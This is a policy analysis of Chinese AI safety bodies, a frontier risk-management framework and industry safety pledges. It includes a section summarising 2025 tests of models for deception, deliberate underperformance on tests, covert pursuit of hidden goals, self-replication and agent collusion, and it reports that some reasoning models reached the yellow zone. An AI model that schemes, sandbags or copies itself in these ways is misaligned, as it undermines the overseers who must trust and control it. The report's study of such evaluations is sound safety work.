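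The association's founders knew this model well. They write that foreign institutes are speeding up "evaluation, research, and standard setting", which is close to the three tasks the British institute had set itself. The association took on none of them at first. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, research team or budget, and its website was only in English. Days before the launch, DigiChina found that the site listed ten experts but no director or roles.

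CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, both members, were evaluating models before the association existed. Some of these evaluations covered severe risks, such as whether a model would advise on making dangerous chemicals. Chinese companies can still go to a member for an outside test, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for a new round this year. But these companies deal with CAICT, which can run the tests without the association. The association likewise gives foreign institutes a list of Chinese testers, but it cannot order a test.

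The association was more active by July 2026, when it organised a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including delegates from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing of frontier models and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's own thinking as the main risks. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory explained a model for grading the maturity of an organisation's safety work.

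The association now says that it will keep researching how to evaluate frontier AI and will promote safety standards, which goes further than the role it had in Paris. It had gained no new members, though, and still called itself a collaborative network and a platform for dialogue. The technical work presented came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory. There is no public sign that the association has acquired staff, a budget or a testing programme of its own. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutions should play, which the mandates of the British and American institutes already define for them.

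### Evidence of official backing

Most of the evidence that the Chinese government supports the association comes from the association's own circle. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support". The Tsinghua institute's account of the launch credits "the support of the Chinese government" and describes the association as "representing the Chinese side" in dealings with foreign institutes. Outside that circle, the official list of side events in Paris described the association as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. The best single piece of evidence comes from Elmgren and colleagues, who report that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, publicly confirmed the government's backing.

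Despite the association's backing, no ministry has publicly taken charge of it. Its members keep their separate identities, and several answer to different parts of the state. Singer and colleagues suspected that the Commission might be the association's sponsor. If so, the association is somewhat removed from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that approves chatbots before release. The association's experts would then have to persuade another agency to act on a recommendation about testing for biological risks before it affected any company.

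### A victory for the experts, or a seat abroad for the state

Singer and colleagues call the launch a significant victory for a small group that had long warned of catastrophic risk. The founding text supports this view. It named existential risk, whereas France and India, announcing their own institutes a month earlier, in January 2025, did not discuss the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI. Singer and colleagues also point to an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. Its official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

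The leadership went further in July 2026, when Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of his World AI Conference speech to safety (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). He repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The association's experts may well have helped, but the Third Plenum had asked for a safety supervision system seven months before the association's launch. Monitoring, warning and response are also ordinary terms in Chinese emergency planning, so they could have appeared in the speech without an AI safety expert's involvement.

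The association's design supports the view that it exists mainly to represent China abroad. The Plenum asked for supervision, but the body that followed was set up for dialogue with foreigners, and most Chinese officials would have no reason to visit its website. Xue introduced it in Paris as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Geopolitechs reports that the Chinese delegation saw the Biden administration's network of institutes as an attempt to standardise model testing within the West and leave China out. That would have given the government a motive to create a counterpart, which would make it harder to exclude China on the ground that it had nobody to send. Singer and colleagues praise the experts but think the government's support came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions.

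We think the second account better explains why the government agreed and why the association has no duties at home. The experts' influence is easier to see in the choice of the association's leaders and in the English text's statements about catastrophe. We give that text somewhat less weight because the experts wrote it for a foreign audience and the Chinese version is milder. Official opinion in China has also moved only part of the way toward the experts' views. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. A domestic role, such as running tests that companies must pass, would be much stronger evidence that the experts had changed policy.

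### Talks with the United States

If the state wanted the association mainly as its representative, one might expect it to take part in talks between China and the United States. The first official round, in Geneva in May 2024, took place before the association existed. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The association could in principle help fix this mismatch, since its members include people who test models professionally.

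In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed on a new government dialogue about AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter, covered the views of scholars at Tsinghua, Fudan University and a leading foreign policy think tank, but did not mention the association. Xiao Qian did not mention it in September either, although she is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that Fu leads, and the centre had co-hosted the association's evening meeting in July. She credited the International Dialogues and other Track 2 talks with already covering many of the technical issues, and noted that Beijing had not yet published an agenda for the official talks. Later that month Xi and Trump met again, and Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios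 reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). There is no public sign that either government has given the association a role in the dialogues or the incident channel.

The association's members have a better claim to influence through their own work. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a report by Fu's centre, counts 14 rounds of dialogue with Brookings since October 2019 and draws lessons from them for the official talks. Each side has also published three reports on AI terms, which help with words like *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Xiao and an American counterpart described this work on stage in July 2026, according to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). The work began more than five years before the association and would presumably have continued without it.

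The association's lack of authority may be the main obstacle to its playing a larger part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise what follows. The association's members can evaluate models and propose thresholds, but only the government can make thresholds binding. Xiao describes the same problem in both countries as an "expertise-authority gap" and suggests starting with emergency contact points between the relevant agencies. A university-based network could advise such a contact point, but a government would be unlikely to rely on it to serve as one in a crisis.

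### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has since created a second international body for AI, with governments as its members. Premier Li Qiang announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China, as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. The organization aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South. There is no public sign that the association has a formal role in the new organization.

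The new organisation and the association have different audiences. KBC and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) name Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the organisation's founders, and none of the founders they name was among the first ten members of the network of safety institutes. The association's guests at the same conference came from countries such as Britain, Singapore and the United States. The new organisation is also outside the United Nations, which the association's founding text had placed at the centre of AI governance. Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

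Some of the association's ideas could still reach the organisation, because its founding text asked leading countries to help others build capacity for safety testing. Xi's most concrete offer at the conference was 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. It is unknown whether any of the courses will teach people to test a model for dangerous abilities. The association's members are among the few Chinese bodies that could teach this.

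## The risk framework written by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Five months after the association's launch, one of its members, Shanghai AI Laboratory, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI. The framework is a guide for developers on testing AI models for severe risks and acting on the results. The two organisations released version 2.0 in July 2026. The framework is the clearest case of an intermediary co-writing a Chinese safety text, but the laboratory had already published some of the central ideas in a paper without Concordia AI.

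### The AI-45° Law

In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) plot AI progress with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. If the two improve at the same rate, a model follows a 45-degree line. They allow some departure from this line but think AI has fallen far below it, a condition they call "crippled AI". The greatest danger is in the lower right of the graph, where systems are very capable and poorly safeguarded.

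This "law" is a recommendation about how AI should develop. It is hard to apply literally because a 45-degree line has a clear meaning only if both axes use comparable units, and nobody has a unit of safety that corresponds to a unit of capability. Changing the scale of either axis would move some models from one side of the line to the other.

The paper's two warning lines were more useful. Yang and colleagues credit IDAIS for their red lines and list all five. They add a "Yellow Line" of early-warning thresholds, with basic testing below it and stricter assurance above it. They say the concept is meant to "complement and extend" existing frameworks such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policies.

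The laboratory cited a Western company's safety framework seven months before the joint framework appeared. All four authors worked at the laboratory, one of whom, Zhou Bowen, was also at Tsinghua, and none came from Concordia AI. Singer's point that Chinese drafters have a reason to leave out foreign sources evidently applies less to a research paper in English than to an industry pledge.

It is harder to say how the idea of a yellow line reached the laboratory. Two of the paper's writers, Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao, had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice three months earlier. The paper's two levels of testing closely follow that statement, and its keywords include "Global Public Good", a phrase from the statement's title. Zhou, however, had proposed yellow lines before the Venice meeting, so the meeting may explain some of the paper's wording but can't explain where the laboratory first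 got the idea.

Zhou could have got the idea from Anthropic's policy, which was already public, or from the discussion of early warnings at Concordia AI's forum during the Shanghai conference. Concordia AI may have helped through the forum without writing any of the paper.

Much of the paper is about technical research and has little to do with thresholds. Yang and colleagues adapt the "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl, an American computer scientist, and sort safety methods into three layers:

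- **Approximate alignment:** for example, training a model on answers that fit human values.
- **Intervention:** methods that let people inspect or correct a model's reasoning.
- **Reflection:** systems that examine and revise their own decisions.

They describe OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, as a basic example of reflection. The joint framework follows a different plan, taken from risk management.

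### Six stages

The plan of version 2.0 has six stages. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, use the same six in a companion text for open-weight models, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. A developer would work through them as follows:

1. **Risk identification:** find and describe the ways a model could cause severe harm.
2. **Risk thresholds:** decide which outcomes are unacceptable and which early signs call for more caution.
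3. **Risk analysis:** test the model throughout its life to see whether it has crossed a yellow line.
4. **Risk evaluation:** use the results to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. **Risk mitigation:** add safeguards and reassess until the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. **Risk governance:** give committees and review boards responsibility for making sure that all this happens.

In AI research, "evaluation" usually means a test of a model. The framework instead treats testing as part of risk analysis and uses "evaluation" for the judgement that follows. General risk management uses the words in the same way, and international standards divide risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation.

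The laboratory's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts risks into four kinds by what triggers them. In misuse, a malicious person uses the model to do harm. In loss of control, the model tends to undermine human control, or people gradually give up oversight. Accidents come from an operator's mistake or a model's misjudgement, especially in critical infrastructure, where one failure can lead to others. Systemic risks come from a poor fit between AI and existing institutions, so no test of a single model can fully measure them.

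The framework covers more kinds of risk than the IDAIS red lines, which cover some misuse and some loss of control. It also includes accidents and systemic risks, which are closer to what regulators of power stations or banks already worry about. This might help the framework reach Chinese officials who do not expect AI to escape human control.

### How the lines and zones work

A developer using the framework considers three things together, which the laboratory shortens to "E-T-C":

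- **Deployment environment:** where the model runs, who can use it, and what oversight applies.
- **Threat source:** who or what could start the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** the ability that makes the harm possible, for example writing a working cyberattack.

The same ability can be low-risk in one setting and high-risk in another. For example, a model that finds faults in laboratory procedures might be acceptable in a supervised university laboratory, where staff know each user, but would be more worrying on a public website with anonymous accounts.

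The first edition of Liu and colleagues' report, published in July 2025 as a practical application of the framework, uses these three factors to write red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. The December 2024 paper defined the yellow line slightly differently, as a level of capability. Using scenarios keeps attention on how harm would happen, but testers can't score a scenario directly, so they still have to choose measurable signs that it has become possible.

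The zones then determine what the developer should do:

| Zone | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is manageable | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | The model has crossed an early-warning line | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | The model has crossed a red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until safeguards reduce the risk enough |

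Tse and colleagues describe version 2.0's yellow zone in more detail. The zone's main measures are checks on users' identities, limits on what users can send to and receive from a model, and oversight of where and how people deploy it.

Because the framework lets a developer choose between suspending "development, deployment or both", the developer could withhold a red-zone model from the public but continue training it. The Seoul Commitments rule out both development and deployment in such a case, so the laboratory's wording is probably weaker on this point. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), an outside account of the July 2025 framework, uses similarly cautious wording, stating that crossing a red line "can trigger" restrictions on development or release.

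### Biological misuse, from scenario to decision

Suppose someone with little laboratory experience wants to grow a dangerous pathogen. They can already find published instructions, but the experiment keeps failing and they cannot tell why. They describe each failure to a public chatbot, which identifies the mistake. The environment is an open service with anonymous users, the threat source is a malicious outsider, and the enabling capability is troubleshooting, which may be the main thing this person lacks.

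A red line is the outcome to prevent, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". It also names two of the tests. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench covers practical tasks in biology research. For the 2025 report, the laboratory tested whether models could find errors in experimental protocols, whether they had hazardous knowledge, and whether they refused to share it.

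Testers then have to judge whether the scores mean a model has crossed the line. A high score on a knowledge test doesn't show that a novice could now make a pathogen. Troubleshooting tests are closer to that scenario, but correcting a protocol on a screen is still easier than correcting a failed experiment in the lab.

In July 2025 Liu and colleagues could not rule out that most of the models they tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. They said a stronger claim would need more detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. The framework requires stronger safeguards and controlled deployment for yellow-zone models, but it isn't obvious what a developer should do when a model's zone is uncertain. A cautious developer would treat the model as yellow until further tests cleared it, though others could argue that nobody had shown a breach.

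Controlled deployment was already impossible for 13 of the 18 models, because anyone could download them and a developer cannot check the identity of someone who runs a model on their own computer. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem with version 2.0, and Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the companion text because of it. It is a serious weakness in a framework for Chinese developers, because so many of them release their models' weights.

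### Western, international and Chinese elements

The framework combines ideas from several places. For some of them there is good evidence of origin:

| Element | Probable origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | IDAIS | Yang and colleagues name the dialogues and repeat the five lines |
| Yellow lines | Anthropic and IDAIS | Yang and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy, and their wording resembles the Venice statement |
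| Identification, analysis and evaluation | International standards | The standards use the same terms, and Tse and colleagues cite one of them |
| 45-degree principle | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen proposed it in July 2024 |
| WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench | United States | American research groups wrote both tests |

The table leaves out the three-part E-T-C analysis, whose origin is unclear. The analysis resembles ordinary threat modelling in security work, and either organisation could have put it together.

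The risk areas also have mixed origins. When Liu and colleagues introduce the idea of frontier risks, they openly draw on Western sources, citing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. But TC260's first framework had already covered several of the same risks, so a Chinese reader could recognise them from a state document without having read a Western company's policy.

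Most of the five red lines on the IDAIS list have a counterpart among the laboratory's seven test areas. The line on autonomous replication or improvement corresponds to two of them, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Power seeking has no area of its own, perhaps because "unduly" increasing a system's influence is hard to measure. The laboratory added persuasion and collusion between AI agents, which are not on the IDAIS list. The Chinese state has long worried about influence over public opinion, so persuasion may have been an easy addition to defend at home. But Western researchers also study persuasion, so its inclusion alone is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

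### The tests of July 2025

The first edition of Liu and colleagues' report came out in the same month as the framework. The laboratory tested models from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The models ranged from about 7 billion parameters to 685 billion for DeepSeek's. Evaluators stopped adding models on 10 July 2025.

They first measured the models' general ability in coding, reasoning, mathematics, following instructions, knowledge and tasks that require a model to act over several steps. This let them compare a model's risks with its overall ability. On GAIA, a test of multi-step assistant tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2, DeepSeek's R1 scored 50.3, and Meta's smallest Llama model scored 4.9.

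They ran most of the general tests with OpenCompass, which comes from a Chinese open-source project. Their other main tool was Inspect, developed by the British AI safety institute, which is better suited to tasks in which a model uses tools or works with files. Inspect is also open-source, so the laboratory needed neither an intermediary nor an agreement with the British government to use it. Free software may spread testing methods between countries more effectively than any dialogue.

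The results varied considerably by area:

| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers in hacking exercises, and turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical | Hazardous knowledge, refusals and protocol troubleshooting | Most models may be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
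| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and deliberately underperforming on tests | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to follow a goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying a working version of itself to other machines without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
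| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone given |

No model crossed a red line. Liu and colleagues did not assign collusion to a zone because it is a systemic risk, and they did not think it could be assessed from the relationship between a model's capability and its risk alone.

This result is less reassuring because the tests left out some of the most capable models then available, which might have done worse. They included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but not the larger Opus 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also left out the laboratory's own InternLM models and those of Zhipu AI, even though Zhipu AI had already signed the Seoul Commitments.

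If most ordinary chat models are in the yellow zone for persuasion, then by the framework's standards most companies should have been more tightly controlling the deployment of these models, which they had already released to the public. Either the yellow line is too low to help with decisions, or the industry was ignoring a real warning. The second possibility deserves some weight, but a line that nearly every model crosses won't help a company decide which models to hold back.

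The test for uncontrolled AI research covers a narrower risk than its name suggests. Liu and colleagues describe a model that appears to accept its developers' goal but secretly works towards another. Many people would take the term to mean that AI systems improve other AI systems faster than people can follow. The risk that Liu and colleagues describe is important, but a good result on the test provides little evidence about how fast AI might speed up its own development.

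Liu and colleagues also reported that newer models had gradually lower safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. Results from Concordia AI's own monitoring platform later showed that safeguards against misuse were improving in early 2026. The two findings cover different models, periods and tests, so both may be right.

### Later editions

The framework and the laboratory's test reports have separate version numbers. The framework and the first test report appeared in July 2025. Version 1.5 of the test report followed on 15 February 2026, and version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026.

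Version 1.5 updates the tests. Liu and colleagues reassessed cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, using more complex cyber scenarios and testing how well newly released models could persuade one another. They did not reassess biological and chemical risks, although the first report had left these the least settled. The laboratory had probably not dropped the other two areas, since its project page still listed all seven in April 2026. The page also offers software for outside use, including DeepSafe, a testing toolkit with more than 25 datasets.

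Version 2.0 seems to keep the framework's basic design. It has the same four kinds of risk and the same red and yellow lines. It sets specific red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The biggest addition is probably outside the framework, in the companion text for open-weight models.

### Concordia AI's share of the work

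The two organisations share credit for the framework, but the laboratory has mostly presented the tests as its own. In the first test report, from July 2025, Liu and colleagues cite the framework as the work of both organisations, but all 36 authors are listed under the laboratory. One, Yawen Duan, has the same name as a researcher who worked for Concordia AI in 2024, and another, Weibing Wang, has the same name as a Concordia AI contributor to the companion text. If these are the same people, Concordia AI's involvement went beyond the framework. Neither name is among the 21 authors of version 1.5.

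Concordia AI has also used the framework without the laboratory. It wrote the companion text with Z.ai, using the same six stages and the same analysis of environment, threat and capability. Concordia AI therefore probably did more than lend its name to the framework in 2025.

Our best guess is that the laboratory contributed the red and yellow lines, which it had already published, and that Concordia AI did more to turn them into a procedure. Yang and colleagues had not settled where to put the lines and had called for a scientific consensus on the question. Concordia AI had attended the Seoul summit, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and it followed such documents closely. But the laboratory's researchers could read the same documents, so it might well have produced something similar alone, perhaps later or with less attention to governance.

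### Who has adopted the framework

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the framework as an example for developers to follow. Neither the laboratory nor Concordia AI can commit any company to it.

Z.ai has come closest, through its staff's work on the companion text. Co-writing a guide is a stronger sign of interest than attending a forum, since the company put its name on the recommendations, but it is not a promise to test every new Z.ai model against the framework's lines and publish the results.

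Zhou Bowen's page on a Tsinghua website says that international AI safety institutions have "adopted" the July 2025 test report by Liu and colleagues, but it doesn't name them. "Adopted" might mean that they used the tests, borrowed part of the method or simply cited the report. The claim is weak evidence that anyone has taken up the framework, because it is about the test report and comes from one of that report's authors.

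The laboratory has used the framework more than anyone else, but mainly to assess other developers' models. It had no power to delay those models or add safeguards to them, so its tests led to risk classifications rather than decisions. A harder test of the framework would be for a developer to use it on a model it wanted to release. The developer would have to choose the tests and the scores that count as a warning, give someone the authority to stop the release, and accept the commercial cost if the model's risk was rated too high.

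## The industry-wide safety pledges and their overlap with the Seoul Commitments

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI could only recommend thresholds to Chinese developers, whereas CAICT could get companies across the industry to sign a pledge. In December 2024, seven months before the laboratory's framework came out, seventeen companies signed the AIIA Commitments, which CAICT had written. These overlap considerably with the Seoul Commitments on testing and transparency, but they lack the clauses that could oblige a company to hold a model back.

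### How CAICT produces a pledge

CAICT writes the text and the AI Industry Alliance brings in the companies. CAICT acts as the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. In a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT states that it researched, drafted and published the Commitments through the alliance.

The industry ministry, which oversees CAICT, also guides the alliance. Singer describes the ministry's backing for the Commitments as implicit but thinks it still matters, because Chinese industry initiatives tend to follow government priorities and an earlier alliance pledge helped prepare for later regulation. A company may therefore sign partly to stay on good terms with a ministry that could regulate it. Companies also risk little by signing, because the Commitments contain no penalties.

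The signatories are a more mixed group than those of the Seoul Commitments. Some build large general-purpose models, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI and ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine). But the list published by the China AI Industry Alliance also includes China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary, the cybersecurity company 360, and Megvii and SenseTime, which are best known for image recognition. Moonshot AI, whose reasoning model Singer ranks with OpenAI's o1, is not on the list. CAICT needed a text that both telecom operators and chatbot developers could sign, which may partly explain why so much of it concerns data and infrastructure.

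CAICT also runs a website where companies describe how they have carried out the Commitments, and 18 had done so by the end of July 2025. By January 2026 the number of signatories had risen to 22. CAICT tests models as well, and planned to hold its 2026 tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. Most of the test results it reported in 2025 were anonymous, as ChinAI points out, so outsiders usually can't compare what a company promised with how its model performed.

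### The two texts, clause by clause

The best available Chinese wording is in CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the expanded version of July 2025. In English, its first five commitments match the December 2024 text almost word for word, and the few differences seem to be translation corrections. For example, "database" became "knowledge base", which is what 知识库 means. The Chinese text of those five commitments was therefore probably much the same in December. CAICT rewrote the sixth, on research, so the table gives the December English for it.

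| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Internal governance with assigned roles, responsibilities and resources | A safety team or structure and a named person in charge |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | 红队测试 (red-team testing) by a specialist team before release or update |
| Thresholds | Levels at which severe risk becomes intolerable, and checks on how close a model is to them | 安全风险基线 (safety or security risk baselines) that suit actual needs |
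| Promise not to deploy | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | None |
| Transparency | Public reports on capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses | Public disclosure of functions, fields of use, limitations and possible risks |
| Research | Priority for research on societal risks | Research on bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI |
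| Data security | None for training or user data | Action against data poisoning, encryption and access controls |
| Infrastructure security | Protection of unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders | Monitoring of hardware and software, penetration tests and incident response |
| Open source | None | Appropriate safety measures when releasing a model openly |

The Seoul Commitments are also narrower in scope, covering only frontier AI and severe risks, while the AIIA Commitments cover AI models in general. The AIIA Commitments call for particular attention to large models and how well they understand, reason and make decisions in settings such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A hospital chatbot that gives wrong dosages clearly falls under that clause, which does not seem aimed at models that help someone make a pathogen.

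### What dropped out and what CAICT added

The most important parts of the Seoul Commitments missing from the AIIA Commitments are the thresholds and the promise to stop. Test results that CAICT released in July 2025 show why these matter. The tests covered 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which had all signed the AIIA Commitments. According to Concordia AI, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. CAICT rated two of the models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

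If a company had found this out about its own model before release, it would have kept its promise to test under the AIIA Commitments. It would also need a process for responding to the risk, but it could decide that a warning in the model's documentation was the right response. Under the Seoul Commitments, it would have to compare the result with a threshold it had already set, and might have to withhold the model.

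Several smaller Seoul promises are also missing, including outside red-teaming, incentives for outsiders to report flaws, and labels for AI-generated audio and video. The Seoul signatories also had to publish a safety framework by the next summit and explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in assessing their risks. Labelling may have seemed unnecessary in a voluntary pledge, since CAICT's January 2026 report treats it as an ordinary compliance duty. The other omissions are harder to explain, and together they remove most of the ways an outsider could check a company's work.

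The additions are mostly practical. Companies promise to detect and deal with data poisoning (the insertion of corrupt material into training data), to keep user files from leaking through a model's answers, and to assign responsibility after a security incident. The clause on open source could matter more, but it is a few words long and lets each company decide which measures are appropriate.

Singer suggests an economic reason for leaving out the thresholds. The government wanted AI to boost growth and was anxious to show that it was not repeating its Covid-era crackdown on technology companies, so red lines could have looked too restrictive. That seems plausible, and the concern would be stronger for a think tank under the industry ministry.

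Another possibility is that CAICT's staff thought the pledge kept the main point of the Seoul Commitments. In January 2026 CAICT summarised the Commitments as a promise by developers to complete specified tests before release, with no mention of thresholds or of stopping, and credited them to Britain's AI safety institute rather than to the two governments that announced them. Its staff may have read the text the same way in 2024. But ignorance of thresholds in general can't be the explanation. In July 2024, five months before the pledge, Wei Kai of CAICT spoke at the Shanghai forum where Bengio and Meserole argued for them.

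### Where the translation creates or hides a likeness

Some clauses look closer to the Seoul Commitments in the official English version than in the Chinese, and one looks further away. The examples here come from the July 2025 text, which is in both languages.

| Chinese | Official English | Closer rendering | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 功能 | capabilities | functions | Creates a likeness to Seoul |
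| 公开披露 | provide clear information | publicly disclose | Hides a likeness to Seoul |
| 场景 | critical domains | settings | Makes the testing sound more concerned with severe harm |
| 社会信任 | trust of the international community | trust of society | Implies a foreign audience |
| 红队测试 | red-teaming experts | red-team testing | Little change: the likeness is real |

The difference between "functions" and "capabilities" matters most. In Western safety frameworks, a capability is anything a model can do, intended or not, and developers look for dangerous ones. A function is usually something the product is meant to do. A company could meet the Chinese wording by disclosing that its model translates documents and writes code, without having looked for dangerous capabilities.

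The word "frontier" causes a similar problem. The English heading of the sixth commitment mentions "frontier safety and security research", and a reader who knows the Seoul text will think of the most capable models. But the Chinese word 前沿 means the cutting edge of any field. The examples given in December were agents and embodied AI (AI systems with bodies, such as robots), new applications that can run on quite modest models.

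The English "baseline" is a fair translation of 基线, but readers can easily mistake it for a threshold. In its January 2026 report, CAICT links safety baselines in model development to uniform standards that a model must meet for admission. It uses a different term, 能力阈值 ("capability thresholds"), when describing Western tests for dangerous abilities. CAICT therefore had a term for thresholds but did not use it in the pledge. A baseline could still serve the same purpose if a company refused to release a model that fell short of it. None of the signatories promised that, and the Chinese text allows each of them to set a baseline to suit its "actual needs".

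The translation of *anquan* also varies from clause to clause, and the July version often has "security and safety" where the December version had "safety and security". Counting how often "safety" appears would therefore show only the translator's preference.

### Singer's case for a Seoul origin

Singer concludes that the Seoul Commitments "directly inspired" the Chinese text, based mainly on a list of shared elements: self-regulation, red-teaming, transparency, research on the risks of large models, and a promise to use AI on global challenges.

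He overstates two of the similarities. He writes that both groups promised red-teaming to identify severe threats, but only the Seoul text mentions such threats. He also writes that both promised transparency towards governments. The AIIA signatories promise transparency to "all stakeholders", which might include the government, while the Seoul signatories expressly agree to share sensitive details with their governments.

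The order of the promises supports him better than the wording does. The opening paragraph of the Seoul Commitments lists eight existing good practices, starting with red-teaming, followed by information sharing and security, and ending with public reporting, research on societal risks and the use of AI on the world's greatest challenges. After an opening commitment on safety teams, the AIIA text covers, in order, red-teaming, security, public disclosure, research and the use of AI on society's challenges. The last item is the strongest evidence, because it has little to do with safety and two groups of drafters would be unlikely to end a safety pledge with it by chance.

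The pledges resemble the Seoul Commitments almost entirely in the opening paragraph. They have much less in common with the numbered commitments that follow it, which contain the thresholds and the promise to stop. Seoul's opening paragraph, published in May 2024, closely follows the voluntary commitments that leading American AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, which cover the same eight subjects in the same order. A drafter who had only the American text could have written very similar pledges.

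The Seoul Commitments still seem the more likely source, or at least one of two. They were recent, and Zhipu AI had signed them. CAICT's January 2026 report also lists the two pledges together as examples of industry self-regulation, though it doesn't say that one led to the other. Singer is probably right that the drafters borrowed from abroad, but his evidence supports a narrower claim than convergence because they borrowed the least demanding part.

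### No public trace of an intermediary in the drafting

CAICT's staff could have borrowed from the Seoul Commitments without an intermediary, and no public acknowledgement, record of consultation or participant's account of the drafting suggests that one was involved. CAICT credits the work to itself and the alliance. Singer and Elmgren and colleagues write in detail about Chinese safety experts elsewhere, but they name no outside expert as a contributor to the pledges.

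The only documented link between Concordia AI and the pledges is its position on the alliance's safety governance committee. There is no public record of whether the committee discussed the draft or, if it did, what Concordia AI said. In its newsletters from late 2025 and spring 2026, Concordia AI credits the pledges to CAICT and the alliance and claims no part in them, though modesty or confidentiality could explain that.

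The pledge's text is a better guide to the intermediaries' influence than the committee list. Concordia AI and the IDAIS participants had both argued for red lines and early warnings earlier in 2024. If either had had much say over the text, it would probably include some version of a threshold. They may have argued for one and lost, or they may have got the mention of "uncontrollable elements" into the research clause. Outsiders cannot tell without drafts or interviews.

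The way CAICT researches its reports also makes an intermediary less necessary. Its January 2026 report thanks a dozen organisations, including three universities, the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, but not Concordia AI, Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy or Shanghai AI Laboratory. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that the writers came from CAICT, the alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. He was struck by how closely they followed foreign work, including a German study of jailbreaks. The acknowledgements come from a later document and can't prove who helped with the pledge, but together with Ding's observations they suggest that CAICT consults companies, banks and law faculties,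 and gets its foreign ideas by reading.

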